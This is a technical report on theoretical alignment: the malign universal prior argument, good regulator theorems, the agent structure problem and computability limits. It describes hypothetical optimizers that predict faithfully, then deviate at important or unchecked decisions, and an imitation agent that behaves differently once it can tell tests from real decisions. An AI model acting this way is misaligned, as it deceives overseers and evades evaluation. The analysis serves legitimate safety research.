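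The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that these programs may hold most of the weight when someone uses the universal prior for an important decision. Mark Xu (2020) spells out the steps of this argument and collects objections to it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Both call the optimizers in these programs consequentialists, meaning agents that have preferences and choose actions for their consequences. The prior is "malign" if these agents steer its predictions towards goals its user doesn't share.

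The argument is about the weight that remains after a long stream of data has ruled out most programs. Short strings of data are fairly safe. One reader of Xu's post pointed out that people test random number generators on strings of about 64 bits, and few programs simulating a universe with intelligent life would stop after that many.

### Short programs for whole universes

The shortest program for a task may do it in a roundabout way. Xu's example is python^10, an invented programming language that ignores every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless it appears ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any python^10 program is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add the command that runs quoted text. If python^10 had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

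A simulated universe could play the same role as the quoted text. Xu lists four programs that predict what a person will type next by simulating the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating the universe may take fewer bits than simulating the Earth, because the universe probably had a simpler starting state. The last program could be shorter still if the other universe has simpler laws.

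Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, illustrates how short such laws can be. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction such as "read this cell every so many steps". He rounds the total up to 16 bytes and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range for a universe whose inhabitants could control the output.

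The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu bases the pattern's size on a pattern of 10 cells that grows forever and one of 12 cells that copies itself in a related game, but nobody has shown that intelligent life would arise from anything so small. The universal prior doesn't penalise running time, so the program can run long enough for intelligent beings to evolve and then discover that their universe has simple laws and that their actions may therefore affect the universal prior.

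### Comparing the two weights

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict a stream of bits from a camera. The intended program has to specify the laws and starting state of our universe, which camera to read, how to read it, and when to start. Christiano expects that specifying the camera takes many bits, because nothing in physics singles it out.

The rival program specifies a universe, a starting time and a simple output channel, such as a single cell. It predicts the camera's data only if the beings in that universe control the channel, use it to influence the prior and choose to copy this particular stream. Each of these conditions lowers the program's weight according to its probability. A condition with probability 1/1,000 lowers the weight as much as adding about 10 bits to the program's length.

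The numbers here are invented:

| What the program pays for | Intended program | Beings, favourable case | Beings, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| When to start reading | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| What to read, and how | 130 | 15 | 15 |
| Chance that the beings control and use the channel | – | 15 | 35 |
| Chance that they copy this stream | – | 80 | 110 |
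| Total bits | 200 | 180 | 230 |

The beings' program has about a million times the weight of the intended program in the favourable case and about a billionth of its weight in the unfavourable case.

The first two rows cancel if the universes are about equally complex, because both programs need a universe that supports life and both need to skip a long stretch of history. Xu uses the second point to answer the objection that the simplest channels will have produced a lot of output before any life exists to control them. The intended program can't start at the beginning either, and a very large starting time can have a short description.

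The cost of locating the camera also cancels, though this is harder to see (the derivation is worked out here, following an exchange between Christiano and a critic). Call a stream important if someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision about it. Let the intended programs for all important streams have a total weight of 2^−a. Our stream's intended program has n bits, so it supplies a share 2^−(n − a) of that total. If the beings copy important streams in proportion to these shares, copying ours costs them n − a bits. Let b be the bits it takes to get beings who control a channel and use it. Their program then costs b + n − a in total, which is less than n exactly when

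b < a.

In the table, the favourable case has a = 120 and b = 100, and the unfavourable case has a = 90 and b = 120. The condition depends on whether producing such beings takes fewer bits than singling out the important streams, and it does not involve the camera's location.

Estimates of a vary widely. If one stream in a quadrillion is important, the beings save about 50 bits by ignoring the rest. They can save more by concentrating on users whose universal machine gives the beings' own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10. These savings are smaller than the 128 bits in his 16-byte estimate, but part of those 128 bits cancels against the bits the intended program needs to describe its own universe, so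 the gap is smaller than it looks.

Xu also argues that the data behind an important decision would contain about a megabyte of information, so describing a universe in 16 or even 1,000 bytes would add little to the total. But the beings compete with a third kind of program, which searches simulated universes for streams that people use in important decisions and outputs one of them. This program has the same advantage as the beings but never departs from the data. If it takes c bits to write, the beings also need b to be smaller than c.

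Christiano's critic made rough guesses that total 96 bits for the beings, including 40 for guessing the right channel, and 30 bits for the direct search. Christiano disagreed, arguing that describing a universal prior inside itself takes many bits and that even a simple interpreter can be longer than the rules of a simple universe. He also thought that for any program that looks for important decisions, there would be a shorter, similar program that looks for signals someone made in order to be found. The critic put the difference between those two searches at perhaps 8 to 15 bits. Nobody has written either program, so judgments about which is shorter rest on intuition.

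### Why predictions don't reveal the beings

A program is eliminated as soon as it rules out something that happens, so the beings copy the data faithfully until they reach a decision they want to influence. Until then, their program and the intended one give every observation the same probability, so the odds between them don't change. In the favourable case above, the beings' program is still a million to one ahead after ten billion observations.

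Testing the prior on old data can't help, since both programs pass every such test. The comparison between agents and devices doesn't help either (this application is the report's own). Applied to the output, it would test whether the camera stream looks like the pursuit of a goal, and the result would be the same for both programs, even though beings with a goal write one of the streams.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then departs must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. This is true if the programmer has to write the departure into the code. Xu replies that here the departure follows from the beings' own plans, and the code specifies only their universe and the output channel. The program's weight must still include the probability of the beings' choice, but even a chance of 1 in 32 is equivalent to only 5 extra bits of code.

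### What the error bound rules out

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter call domination the essential property of the universal prior in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011). Because of domination, the mixture of all programs, M, has a total loss that exceeds any one program's loss by at most that program's length, as with the device mixture. This limits the damage the beings can do. The intended program in the table is 200 bits long and predicts perfectly, so M loses at most 200 bits over all time. M loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the truth a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 200 times.

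The beings' share of that damage is smaller still, by this report's own calculation, which assumes that only the two programs in the favourable case are left. A million-to-one lead corresponds to 20 bits. If the beings use a single program to make one false prediction, M gives the truth a probability of about one in a million and loses 20 bits, and their program is eliminated. If they instead use many programs, and half of the remaining weight predicts falsely each time, they can spread the damage over about 20 occasions at 1 bit each, but they still can't control the predictions indefinitely.

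But the bound limits only the number of errors, not their timing or the harm they do to the user. The beings can choose when to give a wrong answer, and a single one is enough if it leads someone to start a war or hand over power.

A reviewer of Xu's post argued that the problem must disappear with enough data before the first real question. In the limit, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior, so the beings have no freedom to deviate. The reviewer added that nobody can know how much data is enough. This report's explanation is that the data before a particular moment can't rule out beings who are waiting for that moment. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the last of them eventually passes. But it can be astronomically late, and no program can compute when it will be.

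The same reviewer pointed out another gap in the guarantee, because it applies only when a program could have generated the data. The universal prior is uncomputable, so if people act on its predictions and the results appear in later data, there may be no program that could generate that data. The reviewer concluded that the malign prior is part of a more general problem with predictors that influence what they predict, and that solving the general problem would probably solve this one too.

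According to a reply to the review, the beings could do harm without any such loop if some important decisions never produce feedback and the beings can recognise those decisions. They could then give false answers only where nobody will check, so their program would never lose weight. This seems right, and it is the clearest case that the bound leaves open.

### Could the beings find the right channel?

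The critic's main objection was that the beings can't learn how their program produces its output. A universal machine writes its output on a tape that nothing inside the simulation can read, so the beings have no evidence to guess from, however intelligent they are. In his example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. That makes 3^80 possible sets of instructions, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. For every machine that writes a 1 somewhere, an equally likely one writes a 0 there.

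Christiano agreed that the beings would know very little about any one machine. They only need the simple ways of reading their universe to be more probable than the instructions for reading one particular camera. In his example, a fraction 2^−1,000 of all output rules read a given camera, and a fraction 2^−600 read the highest-energy events in the universe. Beings who controlled those events would have a 400-bit advantage, before subtracting the bits needed to specify the choice of stream. They could also use many channels, for example by writing the same data in the positions of stars and in thousands of other places.

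The symmetry between 0 and 1 matters less than it seems. If the beings encode the camera's whole history followed by a false prediction, and the machine swaps every digit, the output disagrees with the data from the first bit. That program is therefore eliminated and can't push the prediction the other way, so the loss from a wrong guess about the swap is about 1 bit. The critic later accepted that beings could slightly raise the probability of a particular string by writing it somewhere, but still thought their control would be too imprecise to be worth the effort.

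It is fair to be concerned about effort, since the beings have to use real resources in their own universe. They could reduce the resources they expect to use by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which lowers their weight by about 7 bits. In the favourable case above, that leaves a lead of 13 bits, or about 8,000 to 1. If they started with a thousand times the weight of the intended program, halving their weight would reduce their share of the total only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

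Another objection is that the universal prior is uncomputable. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* notes that beings inside a program therefore can't run the prior or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could search for universes where people use it. A commenter there replied that understanding a prior well enough to influence it can take far less power than using it, because the same problem usually has both fast and slow solutions. This is plausible for rough facts, such as which strings are simple. It is less convincing for the exact prediction at one important moment, and the malign prior argument requires the beings to reproduce a long stream of data without a mistake.

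The beings must also believe that someone will rely on the prior. Xu notes that if every civilisation realises the prior is malign and refuses to use it, nobody has a reason to influence it. The beings would then have only civilisations that haven't noticed the problem left to target. A cautious user could also make the beings' task harder by choosing the universal machine based on a precise detail of history. Beings who can't predict the machine lose the 20 to 30 bits they would gain by concentrating on a favourable one.

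### Would they agree on what to output?

Many simulated civilisations might try to influence the same decision, with different aims. If their efforts cancelled out exactly, they would gain nothing and might not bother.

Xu doubts that the influences would balance. A universe whose description is 10 bits shorter than the next shortest has about a thousand times the weight, so a single civilisation may dominate on any given machine. Civilisations will also care about different decisions. Even if a hundred of them were equally simple and all wanted the same prize, each could try for it with a probability of 1%, and they would rarely interfere with each other. Xu also suggests that they might bargain without communicating, by working out what the others would accept.

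Even if the beings' influences cancelled out, the prior wouldn't give the intended prediction. Suppose the beings' programs have a million times the weight of the intended one, split equally between "yes" and "no". The prior then gives each answer a probability of about one half, even if the intended program gives "yes" a probability of one. The user isn't manipulated toward either answer but loses the information in the data.

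### Limits on length and running time

The universal prior cannot be computed, so it matters whether the argument also applies to computable versions. One defender of the prior suggests keeping only programs of at most N bits that finish within T steps. This finite version has the same kind of error bound, but the bound compares it with the best predictor within those limits rather than the best predictor overall.

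If the argument is correct, a limit on program length does not protect against the beings. In the favourable case their program has 180 bits and the intended one 200, so any limit that keeps the intended program also keeps theirs. A limit on running time helps more, because the beings have to evolve, take control of their surroundings and simulate other universes before they can predict anything. But a strict limit also excludes programs that simulate our own universe from its beginning, leaving only those that predict the camera by some shortcut.

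A speed prior penalises running time gradually. The simple one described earlier halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. Here is the favourable case again under that prior, with invented running times and an invented shortcut.

| Program | Length | Steps | Penalty for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 300 | 10^15 | 50 | 350 |
| Intended program | 200 | 10^60 | 199 | 399 |
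| Beings | 180 | 10^72 | 239 | 419 |

The beings fall from 20 bits ahead of the intended program to 20 bits behind it, and the shortcut beats both. If the shortcut loses an extra thousandth of a bit per observation, the intended program overtakes it after about 49,000 observations and the beings overtake it after about 69,000, though they remain behind the intended program. Xu points out that a civilisation that arose quickly in a very simple universe could still do better than the table assumes.

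The shortcut may also contain an optimizer of its own. One participant in the debate over cut-offs argued that a search through all fast programs might well find a better predictor that happens to have goals. It could predict accurately for any length of time and then make a few deliberate errors within the error bound. The defender of cut-offs replied that one general predictor running inside another would almost never be the shortest program for the job. Xu mentions a related argument by Hubinger that the quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for a program that solves it. To save time on the search, one might accept a program slower than the best available, and that program could use some of its time for other goals. Cut-offs make simulated civilisations less likely, but the remaining programs may still contain optimizers.

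### Does the argument need the universal prior?

*["The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument]* would be an odd place to look for a defence of the universal prior, but

 its story of a manipulated oracle shows how little of the argument depends on that prior. An AI system that does nothing except predict has to advise humanity on whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. People ask it how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later.

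By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, so the oracle infers that most oracles in its position are probably in simulations. It also infers that the simulators would probably favour the aliens, and so would show it an approving president if it recommended surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and the real humans lose their territory.

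This version relies on the number of simulations, whereas Christiano's relies on short descriptions. According to the post, the failure arises partly because the oracle and the humans are in different positions. Simulators who want to influence oracles have no reason to simulate a distant farmer in detail, so the farmer has less reason than the oracle to think he is in such a simulation.

The larger mistake, according to the post, was asking for probabilities without considering how much each case matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the oracle is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times more if it isn't. Someone who weighs both should act as if the situation is real, because that case carries 1,000 times more weight. This helps a decision-maker who already knows what matters, but not someone who uses the same predictor to find out what a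 person values, because simulators could influence that answer too.

A reviewer of Xu's post also thought the details of the universal prior matter little. The reviewer named three ingredients: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which civilisations would run simulations. Because of the second, a hypothesis needs many extra bits to specify the camera's location. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes the world without bridge rules, would remove the need for those bits. With this change, the reviewer expected malign hypotheses to survive but lose their astronomical advantage. A commenter doubted this would be enough, since the beings could still gain by concentrating on important decisions.

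One author who had long rejected Christiano's argument changed his mind. He used to think that if the universal prior gives serious weight to a simulation, its users should too, so there was no attack to worry about. He later realized that the prior doesn't include the assumption that a computer is making the predictions. Under the prior, the observations could as easily come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The fact that they come from a decision-maker's sensors is therefore surprising and needs explaining, and beings who imitate only decision-makers provide a simple explanation. A person who knows that only a physical system can make predictions would not be surprised in the same way.

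He still doubts that the prior is malign in practice, because the simulated universe would have to be simple, and its inhabitants would have to care about other universes and coordinate with any similar civilisations. He also argues that interventions must become rare, because important moments need short descriptions. Fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so they make up at most about 0.1% of the first billion moments. After enough moments without interference, a predictor should gradually come to predict that nobody will intervene, although this could take many years, and the most important decisions might come before then.

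## Does success at a task show that a program contains a model or a goal?

How accurately a program predicts a camera's output reveals little about whether it contains an optimizer. Success at controlling a system might reveal more, since control seems to require knowing how the system works. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove this for any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible. They concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates well, must learn by modelling its environment.

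### What the good regulator theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the state of a system S and the action of a regulator R together determine an outcome Z. The states have fixed probabilities, and the regulator may act at random. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as possible. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to report an outcome, so it is zero if the outcome never varies. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always takes the same action in the same state.

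In an example made up for this report, the weather is cold or mild with equal probability. Heating makes a room warm in cold weather and hot in mild weather. Without heating, the room is cold in cold weather and warm in mild weather. A regulator that heats only in cold weather always keeps the room warm, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If it fails to heat on one cold day in ten, the entropy rises to 0.29 bits.

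To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action in a given state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability to whichever outcome is already more common makes the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them without changing the outcome.

The "model" is therefore just a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the rule can be trivial. Suppose the regulator can also open a window that makes the room cold in any weather. Always opening it also gives an entropy of zero, and requires no information about the weather. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* gives a similar example, in which a regulator does nothing while the streets fill with rubbish. This regulator counts as good because the outcome is perfectly predictable.

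John Wentworth, who wrote *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the 1970 good regulator paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that such theorems define an internal model so loosely that even systems without one qualify. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model.

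Wentworth's repaired version separates learning from acting. The regulator first sees some data and stores a summary, then sees a second input that determines the task. Suppose that whenever two sets of data justify different beliefs about the system, some later task requires different actions. An optimal regulator's summary must then preserve everything the data reveal about the system, and the smallest such summary contains nothing else. Someone who studies a map before learning the destination has to remember the whole map for the same reason.

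This result gives a much better reason to speak of a model, but it requires a wide range of possible tasks and optimal performance. Wentworth considers a different question more promising, namely when a regulator's model mirrors the system's internal structure.

### Ruffini's bound

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with program length, so that a single run can count as evidence without any assumed probabilities for the system's states. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps, and the world produces a readout x. With a null regulator, which only ever sends 0, the same world produces a readout y. The regulator is good if it makes the readout simpler:

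Δ = K(y) − K(x) > 0.

The regulator contains a model of the world, on Ruffini's definition, if the two programs share information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0.

K(W, R) is the length of the shortest program that describes both W and R. If the two programs share only a 100-bit table, M is about 100 bits, because a joint description includes the table only once.

This definition is far weaker than the internal model principle of control theory. Under that principle, a controller for a linear system that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. An on/off thermostat contains no such copy, and the temperature cycles around its setting. The published version of *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026) nevertheless credits the thermostat with a very compressed model, because the thermostat's rule reflects that heating warms a room and that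 rooms respond slowly.

The bound on the posterior probability of a pair (W, R) takes four steps, all of them up to constants:

1. Under the universal prior, a program p that outputs x has posterior probability 2^−|p| / m(x), where m(x) is the total weight of the programs that output x. By the Coding Theorem, m(x) is about 2^−K(x).
2. A fixed routine can run W and R together and print x, so the pair corresponds to a program of about K(W, R) bits. Its posterior probability is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)).
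3. By the definition of M, K(W, R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
4. Running W with the null regulator prints y, so K(W) is at least about K(y).

Substituting the last two steps into the second gives

Pr((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ − K(R)) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^−Δ.

Ruffini drops K(R) from the exponent, leaving only M and Δ. For a gap of Δ = 30 bits and M = 5 shared bits, the bound is C · 2^−25, or about C in 34 million, where the constant C depends on the universal machine. If C is 1,000, the bound is about 1 in 34,000, but if C is above 34 million, the bound is greater than 1 and excludes nothing.

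The probability ranges over all programs that output x, weighted by length. These include a program for every pair of a world and a regulator that would give this readout, and programs that print x without simulating a regulator. The probability does not measure how often engineers or evolution produce regulators without models.

### Why the bound doesn't show that regulators contain models

Sharing more information requires a longer regulator, and dropping K(R) from the inequality hides this (the argument is worked out here). Ruffini reads the inequality without K(R) as a penalty of 2^−Δ that shared information can offset. But a regulator can't share more bits with the world than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most K(R) plus a constant. The exponent M − Δ − K(R) therefore exceeds −Δ by at most a constant, and every pair has a posterior probability of at most about 2^−Δ, however much information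 it shares. In the example, a regulator that shares 5 bits has to be at least about 5 bits long, which lowers the bound from C · 2^−25 to about C · 2^−30.

If two pairs have equally long worlds and equally long regulators, the pair that shares one more bit does have twice the posterior probability. Ruffini also states this result, and it is correct, but an observer rarely knows the regulator's length in advance.

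The bound is also limited to one pair at a time. Ruffini claims that the total probability of all pairs with M at least k bits below Δ is at most a constant times 2^−k. The proof in the 2026 version relies on a theorem that programs k bits longer than the shortest one have a combined posterior probability of at most about 2^−k. Multiplying out the inequalities in that proof gives only a constant bound that doesn't decrease as k grows, because each extra bit halves a program's weight but can also double the number of programs.

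A regulator that forces the output to a constant is a counterexample to the claim itself (this example is also worked out here). Suppose a world stores N random bits and prints them one at a time, except that it prints 0 whenever the regulator sends 1. The regulator always sends 1. The readout is all zeros with this regulator and the random string with the null regulator, so Δ is about N. Yet the regulator shares almost no information with the world, because it only sends a constant signal.

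For N = 30, there are 2^30 such worlds, about a billion. Each pair has a posterior probability of a constant times about a billionth, as the bound requires. Together, the pairs have a share of the probability that stays roughly the same for N = 1,000 or N = 1,000,000. A large gap therefore doesn't make regulators without models exponentially unlikely.

Ruffini's 2026 version itself includes a proof that a regulator can simplify the readout while sharing almost no information with the world. In the proof, the world prints zeros if the regulator's first signals are all 0, and an incompressible string otherwise. As written, the null regulator would also meet this condition, so Δ would be zero. Requiring ones instead restores the gap.

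A low K(x) on its own is weaker evidence still, because the world might print zeros whatever the regulator does. Ruffini acknowledges that even the on and off readouts together don't prove that a given world and regulator share information. The readouts can narrow down which world it is, but this information may come from the readouts themselves rather than from the regulator. Suppose the world multiplies a complicated signal by the regulator's output, and the regulator sends 0. The result is a row of zeros, which suggests that there is a multiplication somewhere but contains no information about the signal.

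### Cancelling noise and reciting it

Some worlds force the regulator to contain information. Suppose the world compares each of its random bits with the regulator's signal and prints 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. To get a row of zeros, the regulator has to send the same random bits as the world. *The Algorithmic Regulator* calculates that if a regulator's signals are random and independent of the world, the chance that the readout's complexity falls Δ bits below its length is at most 2^(1 − Δ). For Δ = 30, this bound is about 1 in 540 million.

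More generally, if one can work out the regulator from the world and the readout, then

K(x) ≥ K(R) − M(W:R), up to a small correction.

If the regulator takes 1,000 bits to describe and the readout only 20, the regulator and the world must share about 980 bits. This is much stronger than a bound on posterior probability because it applies to the particular pair. But it requires knowing how the world responds to the regulator, because a row of zeros looks the same whether the regulator cancelled the noise or switched it off.

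A regulator can also contain information about the world that doesn't contribute to its success. In a variation made up for this report, the world stores 1,000 random bits. If the regulator's first signal is 1, the readout switches permanently to zeros, and later signals have no effect. One regulator sends 1 forever, while another sends 1 and then the world's 1,000 bits. The second shares about 1,000 bits of information with the world, so it contains a detailed model by Ruffini's definition, but both regulators are equally successful because both send 1 first. Their posterior probabilities are also about equal, because a joint description of the world and the regulator already includes the world's bits and needs only a few more bits to make the regulator send them. To show that a regulator uses its information, one would have to change that information and see whether its performance suffers.

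### Does a regulator minimise description length?

Ruffini also claims that a good regulator behaves as if it minimised the complexity of the readout. The theorem behind this applies the Coding Theorem to both readouts:

log₂ [m(x) / m(y)] = K(y) − K(x) = Δ, up to a constant.

For any two strings, whether or not a regulator produced them, the simpler one has more weight under the universal prior. Showing that a regulator minimises complexity requires comparing the result with what the regulator could have done instead. A regulator that reduces the readout's complexity from 1,000 bits to 400 has a gap of 600, even if sending one different signal would have reduced it to 10. Unlike the gap, optimization power depends on how the result compares with the alternatives.

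The 2026 version calls the theorem a representation statement and says that the regulator need not compute K or solve an optimisation problem. It also acknowledges that any deterministic regulator trivially has a policy, and it counts that policy as the planner of an "as-if" agent. That leaves the goal, "make the readout simple", which is fixed in advance, so nobody can tailor it to the behaviour as they can with U_π.

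But choosing the readout reintroduces the tailoring. Ruffini suggests using an error signal, such as the difference between a room's temperature and its setting. If the setting follows a complicated schedule, a good thermostat makes the error simple but the temperature complicated, so it may look worse than no thermostat when the readout is the temperature. Choosing the error signal therefore requires first deciding what the thermostat is for. A novel-writing system would also have a negative Δ if the readout were the page, since a blank page is simpler.

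### Bits of entropy and bits of information

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's 2004 work on control systems contains a theorem that handles the off switch correctly. The world starts in a random state X, the policy takes an action A, and the world moves to a new state Y. The entropy reduction is H(X) − H(Y). A blind policy chooses its action without any information about X. For any policy,

entropy reduction ≤ largest reduction by a blind policy + I(X; A).

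The blind maximum is taken over every distribution of starting states. I(X; A) is the mutual information between state and action, the average number of bits that the action reveals about the state. Each bit of entropy reduction beyond the blind maximum therefore requires at least one bit of information about the state.

The two kinds of world above illustrate this with ten random bits and a single action. If the action is an off switch, a blind policy can remove all 10 bits of entropy, so success doesn't show that the policy has any information about the state. If the action has to match the state, a blind policy can't remove any entropy, so when a policy removes 6 bits, its action must carry at least 6 bits of information about the state.

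Unlike Ruffini's bound, this theorem rules out a low-information explanation once the reduction exceeds the blind maximum. To apply it, an observer has to know the probabilities of the states and what each action does. Even then, it shows only that there is mutual information between state and action, which a wire that copies a sensor reading to a motor can provide. The policy need not store or predict anything, or represent how the world works. Mutual information also doesn't guarantee a reduction above the blind maximum, since a policy can respond to every detail of the state in a world that its actions don't affect.

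An outcome can have low entropy without achieving a goal, as in the example of the rubbish-filled streets. Wentworth replies that an observer can often construct an outcome variable whose entropy falls as expected utility rises. This makes theorems about entropy relevant to goals, but the observer must supply the utility function, as in the formula for optimization power.

### The agent structure problem

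Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth later clarified the question, which researchers now call the agent structure problem. In one working version, an architecture is agent-like if it has a model of the world that it updates from observations, a representation of what it values, and a planner that uses the model to find actions with valued results.

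Success in one environment doesn't show that a program contains a model or a goal. A program that follows the left wall will always find the exit of a maze without loops, even though it has no map or plan. One way to formalize the problem is therefore to test policies in many environments, keep those that perform nearly as well as possible for a long time, and determine how agent-like the programs that implement them must be.

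A lookup table can pass any such test of behaviour. It lists the best action for every possible history of observations, but has no model, values or planner. With one binary observation per step, a table for 20 steps needs about a million rows, and one for 100 steps needs about 10^30. A limit on program length can exclude these tables, but it must leave room for at least one real agent. The hope is that, as the test gets longer and the required performance gets closer to perfect, the only programs short enough to pass are those with something like a model, values and a planner.

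Nobody has proved that a program must contain a model or a goal to succeed at a task. The claim isn't yet a precise conjecture, because there is no accepted measure of how agent-like a program's structure is. The universal prior favors short programs but doesn't determine their structure. The shortest program that performs well might mix its knowledge and values so thoroughly that neither can be identified as a separate part.

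Research has made more progress on models than on goals. According to a comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that one can deduce a causal model of the environment from a policy that stays optimal under a wide range of changes to it, or an approximate model if the policy is only nearly optimal. This is a stronger result than a gap in complexity or entropy, because the policy must contain information about what causes what. But the result still concerns the policy rather than the computation, so a large enough lookup table with the same behaviour would contain the same causal information, spread over its rows.

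Success at a task can therefore show that a policy contains information about the world, provided that no uninformed policy could have succeeded. None of these results shows that a program represents a goal. Each starts from a fixed standard of success, and a system can meet that standard because its designer selected it, because it copies another system, or by luck.

### Purposeful behaviour from imitation

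Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, describes an agent that acts purposefully although its definition contains no utility function. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it starts with a weighted mixture of programs. Each program generates complete histories of the agent's actions and the world's responses. The agent acts by sampling from the mixture's prediction of what comes next.

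The rule for updating the weights treats the two kinds of event differently. Observations are evidence, but the agent's own actions are not:

new weight of p ∝ prior weight of p × the probabilities p gave to the observations, given the actions taken.

Suppose two programs agree on how the world responds, but one always turns left and the other always turns right (a toy example made up here). An agent that gives them equal weight is equally likely to turn either way. If it turned left and counted its own turn as evidence, it would rule out the second program and turn left forever, having learned nothing about the world. Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay equal until an observation distinguishes the programs.

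The agent learns what to do from demonstrations. At certain points in the history, a random draw decides whether the world or the agent fills the next gap. If the world fills it, the agent sees an example. If the agent fills it, Ortega compares its action with what the world would have written there. The agent can't tell in advance who will fill the gap, so what it learns from the examples carries over to its own actions.

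Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's actions and these targets is at most r · C, where C is minus the natural logarithm of the true world program's prior weight and r is the highest odds of the agent having to fill a gap. If the program takes 100 bits, C is about 69. With a fair coin, r is 1, so if each gap has one correct answer, the agent makes at most about 69 mistakes on average over all time. If the agent has to fill nine gaps in ten, the limit rises to about 624, because the agent sees fewer examples per action.

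The same guarantee covers any computable way of responding to prompts, including one that follows social norms in some situations, safety rules in others and reward maximisation in others still. If the demonstrations are the best moves in chess positions, the agent comes to play those moves. An observer who applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison to its games would probably conclude that it wants to win, although winning is not part of the agent's definition.

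This challenges the inference from purposeful behaviour to a built-in utility function more than it challenges the idea that goals explain behaviour, because Ortega allows a hypothesis to include a utility function and a choice rule, like any other subroutine. These gain weight when they make the history shorter to describe. "Find the move most likely to win" may well be the shortest way to generate a grandmaster's moves, in which case the agent plays chess by sampling from programs that contain a goal. We therefore can't tell from the agent's definition whether it contains optimizers.

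Ortega doesn't claim that the agent earns high rewards or is safe. The guarantee fails if the choice of examples depends on their content, for instance if the world demonstrates only easy cases and leaves the hard ones to the agent. It also fails if the agent can tell beforehand whether it faces a demonstration or a real decision. A program can then predict every demonstration correctly, so that none counts against it, and still act differently in real decisions.

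## Which of these criteria can be computed?

A predictor that weighs every program is uncomputable, and so are most of the criteria so far, because they use Kolmogorov complexity or the universal prior. Measuring an actual system therefore requires a partial estimate or a different criterion.

### Why no program computes K

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. If this second program is shorter than a billion bits, it prints a string that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, we can replace the billion with a larger number, which takes only a few more bits to write.

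We can still estimate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever a program halts with output x, that program's length is an upper bound on K(x). The lowest bound found so far eventually reaches K(x), but we can't tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might yet output x.

The effect on each criterion depends on where the uncomputable quantities appear in its formula (this analysis is the report's own, and it assumes that programs can compare the utilities involved):

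- Optimization power under the universal prior can be approximated from above. Each newly found program that does at least as well increases the share and lowers the score. A search can therefore show that a result is worth at most 12 bits, but not that it is worth at least 12.
- The posterior probability of an agent, when both mixtures are universal, is a ratio of two sums that keep growing. Estimates can move either way.
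- The agency score, g(G|U) − K(U), also has no one-sided approximation in general. Finding more policies lowers the first term, while finding a shorter description of the goal raises the score.
- Kosoy's g(π) has an easy upper limit, since it can't exceed the length of any program for π by more than a constant. A lower limit requires showing that no short policy does as well.

A theorem of Gregory Chaitin limits when that last requirement can be met. For any sound system of mathematical proof, there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. Otherwise, a short program could search for such a proof and print the string. A proof that a given program has a g far above L would also prove that its policy has a complexity above L, so no such proof exists. Kosoy can show that computable policies with very high scores exist, but no one can prove that a particular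 policy scores far above L. A measure such as her C avoids the problem in principle if it includes running time, because only finitely many programs then fall within a given bound.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A second obstacle, Rice's theorem (1953), applies even to criteria that don't use K. If a property depends only on a program's output for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

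No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it plays chess to win (an example made up for this report). For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then plays strong chess. The new program plays to win if P stops, and never makes a move if P runs forever. A procedure that could always tell whether a program plays chess to win could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

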